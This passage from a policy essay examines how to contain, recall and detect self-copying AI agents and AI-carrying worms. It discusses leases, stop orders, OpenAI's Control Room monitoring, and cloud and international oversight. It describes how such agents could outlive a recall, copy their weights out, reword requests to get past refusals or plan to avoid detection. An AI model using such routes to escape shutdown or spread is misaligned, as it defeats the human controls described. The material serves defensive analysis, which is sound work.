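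Requiring a proof for the gatekeeper is therefore reasonable, especially since AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Requiring a proof for the model would also rule out agents that could operate safely behind a gatekeeper. For a company's own machines, a regulator could require a verified gatekeeper and confinement, and accept inspections and tests as evidence for the assumptions about keys and hosts. On strangers' machines, the regulator could not assume that the hosts were honest, so a proof about the gatekeeper would establish much less.

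A verified gatekeeper also makes later changes easier to approve. If its proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, the company can install a new model without proving the gatekeeper correct again. The company would still have to repeat its trials, because trials of the old model provide little evidence about the new one. It would also need a new signature on the permit, which names one version of the program.

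## Enforcing limits after release

A copy of the repair agent may need to be stopped even if it obeys every limit in its permit. If the patch turns out to corrupt the company's accounts, for example, someone has to halt up to 121 copies. How quickly they can do this depends mainly on who controls the machines.

### Halting a model in its developer's data centre

A developer has the most control over a model that runs on its own computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

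凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. Monitoring software checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and sends Control Room the ID number of any job that should stop. When that job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions briefly instead of checking every request afresh. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room works again.

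These measures work whatever the model outputs, because it cannot produce another word unless the software runs it. But the 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem.

OpenAI can refuse output only on computers it runs, so it also has to keep the model on those computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, calls for containing models in isolated environments during research. Training takes place without an Internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the Internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If a model had already copied its weights to a rented server, stopping the original job would not affect the copy.

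### Recalling copies from a company's machines

The company with the repair agent has less control over its 10,000 machines than OpenAI has over a data centre, because some are laptops that people carry around. It can send a signed stop order, which each host's gatekeeper checks before shutting the copy down. This is quick unless the faulty program has jammed the network, as the Morris worm did.

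A lease covers this case, because a copy that receives no messages stops when its lease runs out. The hard part is choosing the lease's length. Suppose each copy first tries to renew when a third of its lease has passed, and keeps trying until it succeeds or the lease runs out. The last column of the table assumes that the copy budget has failed and that every agent makes one copy every 54 minutes, the speed of Palisade's four-country chain.

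| Length of lease | Outage that every copy survives | Longest that a cut-off copy keeps running | Agents that one copy could become in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40 seconds | 1 minute | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 |
| 4 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes | 4 hours | 16 |
| 24 hours | 16 hours | 24 hours | About 67 million, if there were enough machines |

A lease should therefore be shorter than the time a copy needs to copy itself. Fifteen minutes would be short enough for Palisade's agents but too long for a program as fast as Slammer, which at its initial speed would have doubled more than 100 times in that time.

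A damaged copy might also keep running after its timer expires. The company can guard against this by giving each copy logins that expire with the lease. Other machines will then reject the copy's requests, so the limit no longer depends only on the host running the damaged copy.

After a recall, the company needs to know that every copy has stopped. If it has a record of 121 copies and 118 confirm the order, the missing three may have crashed, lost their connection, or received the order and kept running. The company can't tell remotely which of these happened, so it has to wait for the leases to run out and then have someone inspect those three machines.

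Owners should also be able to remove a copy without the operator's help, since the operator may be unavailable, bankrupt or the source of the problem. The removal tool should delete the program and make the machine reject its permit from then on, because a neighbouring copy can otherwise put the program back, as happened at Xerox.

### Forged orders and stolen keys

Attackers could use a stolen recall key to sabotage the repair by recalling the copies. They have an even stronger reason to steal a key that renews leases, which would let them keep unwanted copies running.

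The company can require more keys to extend the repair campaign than to stop it. Suppose three managers each hold a key, and any one key can stop the copies, but extending the campaign takes two. If each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen, an attacker has about a 3% chance of being able to stop the campaign but only about a 0.03% chance of being able to extend it. The keys may not be independent, though. If the managers keep all three on the same office server, an attacker who breaks into it could steal them all.

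The recall channel should carry only stop orders. Police could replace Emotet because its channel also accepted new software, and a criminal who seized such a channel could do the same. Someone who seizes a stop-only channel can end the repair but cannot repurpose the copies.

Signatures don't prevent an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again later. Each renewal should therefore include a fresh random number supplied by the copy that requested it, and each stop order should name the launch it applies to. Otherwise, an attacker could resend a stop order from March to halt an unrelated repair in June.

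### When the network is cut

Having an agent stop when it loses contact is the safe choice for an office network, but on a battlefield it lets an enemy shut the agent down. If the agent on a military vehicle has a 15-minute lease, anyone who jams the radio for 15 minutes removes the vehicle's defences.

One compromise is for the agent to lose its powers in stages. It could lose the right to copy itself after 15 minutes without contact and the right to delete files after a day, then stop at the expiry date. The agent could go on defending its own vehicle after the first stage, but it could no longer copy itself to a neighbouring vehicle whose agent the malware had destroyed, and that is the main reason to let it copy itself at all. An army that insists on allowing such copying during jamming has to accept that only the permit's fixed limits will control the copies until the jamming ends.

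The "cyber dead hand" that Dubber and Lazar describe does the opposite and attacks when it loses contact. They also argue that the same geopolitical pressures push states to field such agents as soon as they can, even before testing is complete. A rule about lost contact should at least forbid loss of contact from triggering an attack. An agent cut off from its operators may stop or continue with a narrower job, but it should never gain powers.

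### Worms that don't need a developer's servers

Stop orders and leases don't work against a worm whose author left them out. The Toronto worm also ran an open-weight model on hijacked machines, so no AI company could refuse its requests or close its account, which is the usual remedy for misuse. Guan and colleagues deliberately did not let the worm use commercial models through stolen accounts, and concluded that even perfect controls by AI companies would be "structurally irrelevant" to stopping it. The model's built-in refusals don't help much either, because the harness can reword requests automatically.

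They are right about a worm that is already running, but company controls can still matter earlier, when an author might want a stronger commercial model to help write the harness. The controls also keep the worm from using a more capable model later, although Guan and colleagues accept that a future worm could steal account keys if the controls were weak. In Palisade's tests, Anthropic could have stopped a Claude agent in the middle of a break-in by closing one account, but it could not have stopped the Qwen copies that the agent had already installed.

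Using stolen machines also removes the usual economic limit on a worm's spread. Guan and colleagues point out that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims pay for the electricity and processors. A spending cap or a higher price for computing power would not slow such a worm.

### Patching, segmentation and detection

Owners can still make their own machines harder to enter, but in the fastest cases they now have very little time to patch them. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model produced demonstration attacks for 18 of 21 flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Few companies could test and install a patch in that time.

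Spreading took much longer. The Toronto worm needed about five days to reach half the network because it made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. An owner who patches within a day or two may lose some machines to a similar worm but has a good chance of saving most of them. Guan and colleagues expect the time to shrink as models become faster and cheaper. They suggest that owners use AI to find their own weaknesses first and to check automatically that a patch works, since finding a flaw helps little if installing the patch takes a month.

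Network segmentation means dividing a network so that each machine can contact only the others it needs. The Toronto test network had no such divisions, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case, and the worm copied itself to about 62% of the hosts there. At that rate, it would reach about 620 machines on an undivided network of 1,000. If the same network were split into 50 closed segments of 20, the worm would reach about 12 machines before it had to get past the segment's boundary to spread further.

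In practice, network segments are never quite closed, because staff in one need files from another. An outbreak tends to die out if each infected segment infects fewer than one other on average, and it can keep growing if the average is above one. Guan and colleagues also recommend checking identity and permission at every request, including requests from inside the network, so that a login stolen on one machine gives less access to the next.

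Transfers of model weights are easiest to detect on machines with a narrow range of uses. A hospital server that suddenly receives the 54 gigabytes of Qwen3.6-27B ought to set off an alarm. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, the same model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, and downloading it at home looks like downloading a game. An alarm triggered only by large outgoing files would also miss weights downloaded from a public website.

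The worm's behaviour after it arrives may be a better clue. In Toronto, the copies contacted one another in regular patterns and reused the same logins on many hosts, and ordinary monitoring tools can look for both. But the researchers did not design the worm to hide, and they warn that a future worm could use its model to plan how to avoid detection. Measurements from outside the machine are harder to falsify, because a worm with full control of a computer can alter that computer's records but not the readings of an electricity meter that show the graphics processor working all night.

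### What cloud providers can do

A cloud provider controls the hardware its customers' programs run on, so it can switch off a rented machine no matter what the program on it does. Its position is similar to OpenAI's, except that it usually doesn't know what its customers are running and has promised not to look.

Identity checks would help against an agent that has to rent its own machines. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. An agent with money but no legal identity would then need a human accomplice or a false document. Identity checks do much less against a worm on hijacked machines, because the victim rented those machines under a real identity.

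If providers log which account started each machine, when it started and which machines sent it large files, investigators can trace each copy of the software back to the one that made it. Symantec could do this with Stuxnet only because each copy was designed to keep a record of its route. Provider logs would work even if the software kept no such record, and they would also give the provider a list of machines to switch off.

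Providers would have to share these records quickly, because a chain of copies may cross several companies. Palisade's chain reached a fourth country in under three hours, and a formal request for evidence from another country often takes months. A provider can still suspend its own customer's machine at once under its contract, without waiting for the legal process. This could cut off innocent customers, so they should have a fast way to appeal. Suspending a television would require asking its owner's Internet provider to cut the connection.

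### Open weights cannot be recalled

No one can recall a model's weights after they are published. A website can delete the file, but everyone who downloaded it still has a working copy. Regulators who want to control what an open-weight model can do therefore have to act before its release and have it tested in a harness as good as an attacker's.

If the tests show the model is dangerous, the developer still has to choose how to release it. Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters in a survey to compare three policies for models that could help moderately skilled hackers write exploits powerful enough for a worm like WannaCry.

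| Policy | Who can use the dangerous abilities | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with no refusals | Everyone, including defenders | This was the baseline for comparison |
| A closed model with refusals | In principle nobody, though some users get around the refusals | Skilled attackers may steal the weights, and real researchers look much like attackers |
| A four-month head start | Four large software companies and three vetted groups of bug hunters, and then everyone | Four months may be too short, and the later release helps attackers anyway |

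The median expert and the median forecaster both thought that either restriction would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with immediate open release. But answers varied widely, and some respondents expected very little effect. Many thought refusals would mainly stop the least skilled attackers. Some feared that a criminal group might steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service. Under the baseline policy, if AI gave moderately skilled hackers this ability, the median expert put the chance of such a worm in 2026 at 41%, and the median forecaster put it at 15%.

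The disagreement depends partly on whether powerful models help attackers or defenders more, which nobody has settled. Open release gives both sides full access to a model, while refusals hinder both. The survey's numerical estimates are also weak evidence, because each round had only 17 to 21 participants and the researchers finished it before Mythos showed how quickly AI had learned to write exploits. The experts' median forecast was that AI would reach the survey's threshold in 2031.

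Anthropic's release of Mythos resembled the head start, since the company first limited the model to about 150 vetted organisations. It did not publish the weights afterwards, so the objection about later release does not apply until somebody else publishes an equally good model.

The survey asked about worms that people write with AI's help. Worms that carry a model are another argument for keeping the most capable weights closed, because a worm that relied on a closed model would have to keep sending requests to a company that could refuse them. This argument does not apply to weights that are already public, such as those used in the Palisade and Toronto experiments.

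Liability might give developers a reason to test properly, but it works poorly against a worm's author, who is often unknown, abroad or unable to pay. Courts could more easily hold companies liable for selling televisions without a password or a way to install updates. Those companies can fix these flaws cheaply, and their customers and strangers now bear most of the harm. Making the developer of an open-weight model liable is harder to justify, because thousands of people may have altered the model since its release. A fairer rule would make the developer liable for skipping tests that a careful company would have run.

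### Attributing a worm to a state

States can enforce an agreement only if they can establish who broke it. Governments have done this for major worms, though slowly. The British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, about eight months after its release. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the charges amounted mainly to a public accusation with detailed evidence.

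To identify an attacker, investigators compare code with earlier attacks, trace the servers used, and sometimes draw on secret intelligence. All of this evidence can mislead. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korea, but Kaspersky, the Russian security company, found that somebody had forged one of them. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

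AI worms will probably make code comparison less useful for identifying who released a worm. Finding that a worm runs Qwen doesn't narrow the search, because anyone can download Qwen. If the model writes a new attack for each machine, the style of the attacks depends more on the model than on its operators. Investigators can still study the harness and the first machines infected, and cloud logs may help if the worm's author rented servers.

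A state that wanted to show it had kept to a permitted exception could deposit a digital fingerprint of each permit with a neutral body before release. The permit itself would stay secret, but if a worm later caused damage, the state could reveal the permit and prove that the limits had existed in advance. This only helps a state that admits a worm is its own, and a state could not use it to prove that an undeclared worm belongs to somebody else.

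### Inspecting a secret programme

An inspector who visits a military cyber unit will see offices, computers and staff who have been told what not to discuss. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model fit on a memory card, and staff can delete them from the computers before the inspector enters.

Counting computer chips is more promising for very large models. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens would occupy 2,000 advanced processors for about 12 weeks, assuming each processor performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. An inspector might notice a project of that size. But a government that wants a worm can download a suitable model for free and put its effort into the harness. The Toronto worm's model needed only one processor to run.

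Even states that are complying also have a reason to refuse inspection. A missile still works after a foreign inspector has looked at it, but an undisclosed software flaw loses most of its value once another government knows about it and can have it repaired. An inspection thorough enough to establish what a cyber weapon does might well make it useless, which the governments that have to sign the agreement would not welcome.

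The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent. It banned biological weapons but allowed work with dangerous organisms for protective and other peaceful purposes, and it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly inside institutes that also did legitimate research. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft text.

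The Soviet case suggests that an exception helps violators pass off banned work as legitimate, but how much this matters depends on how likely inspectors are to find the work. Suppose they have a 5% chance of finding a secret programme. Under a total ban, finding it proves a violation. If an exception lets the government claim a defensive purpose, and the claim succeeds half the time, the chance of proving a violation falls to 2.5%. Neither figure would deter many governments. If inspectors had an 80% chance of finding the programme, the same exception would matter much more, because it would cut the chance of proof to 40%.

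Released worms are far easier to find than worms kept in a laboratory, because victims and security companies capture copies. An agreement could therefore work best against releases, but an exception for releasing worms onto foreign machines would let violators claim that their releases were permitted. An exception for research on isolated networks would weaken enforcement less, since inspectors would have little chance of finding that research anyway.

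### An international body with nothing to weigh

Several proposals nonetheless include an international body. Scientists at an IDAIS meeting in Venice in September 2024 called for one to ensure that states adopt a minimum set of safety measures, including model registration. Campaigners often have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency as a template. The agency accounts for nuclear material by weight. It treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that someone might be able to make a bomb, and its inspectors look for discrepancies of that size.

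Self-copying software has no stock that an enforcement body can usefully count and reduce. Destroying 99 of 100 copies does not help, because the last copy can replace the rest in an afternoon. The body could count processors, registered models or permits, but none of these counts would show how many undeclared copies exist.

The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban is a better comparison, because it detects explosions instead of counting warheads. It picked up all six of North Korea's declared tests, although the treaty has never come into force. A similar body for worms could run decoy machines around the world, capture copies and publish joint findings about where an outbreak began. With 10,000 decoys scattered among the 4.3 billion IPv4 internet addresses, a worm that searched at random would hit one about every 430,000 attempts. Slammer would have hit one almost immediately. A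 slow AI worm that chose its targets carefully might never hit a decoy, and one that stayed inside a single company's network would not hit one either.

A joint body might make accusations more credible, because governments are reluctant to accept a rival's secret evidence. It would work faster if states agreed in advance to share samples and help shut down infected machines on their territory without first settling who was to blame.

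Some measures protect people even when no violator is caught. Dubber and Lazar want governments to keep military cyber agents out of the hands of rogue groups and to research ways of disabling an agent that has escaped. They also recommend giving essential services manual or other non-digital backups to make them more resilient. For example, a water company whose staff can open the valves by hand can keep supplying water whether the worm came from a criminal, a careless laboratory or a foreign army.
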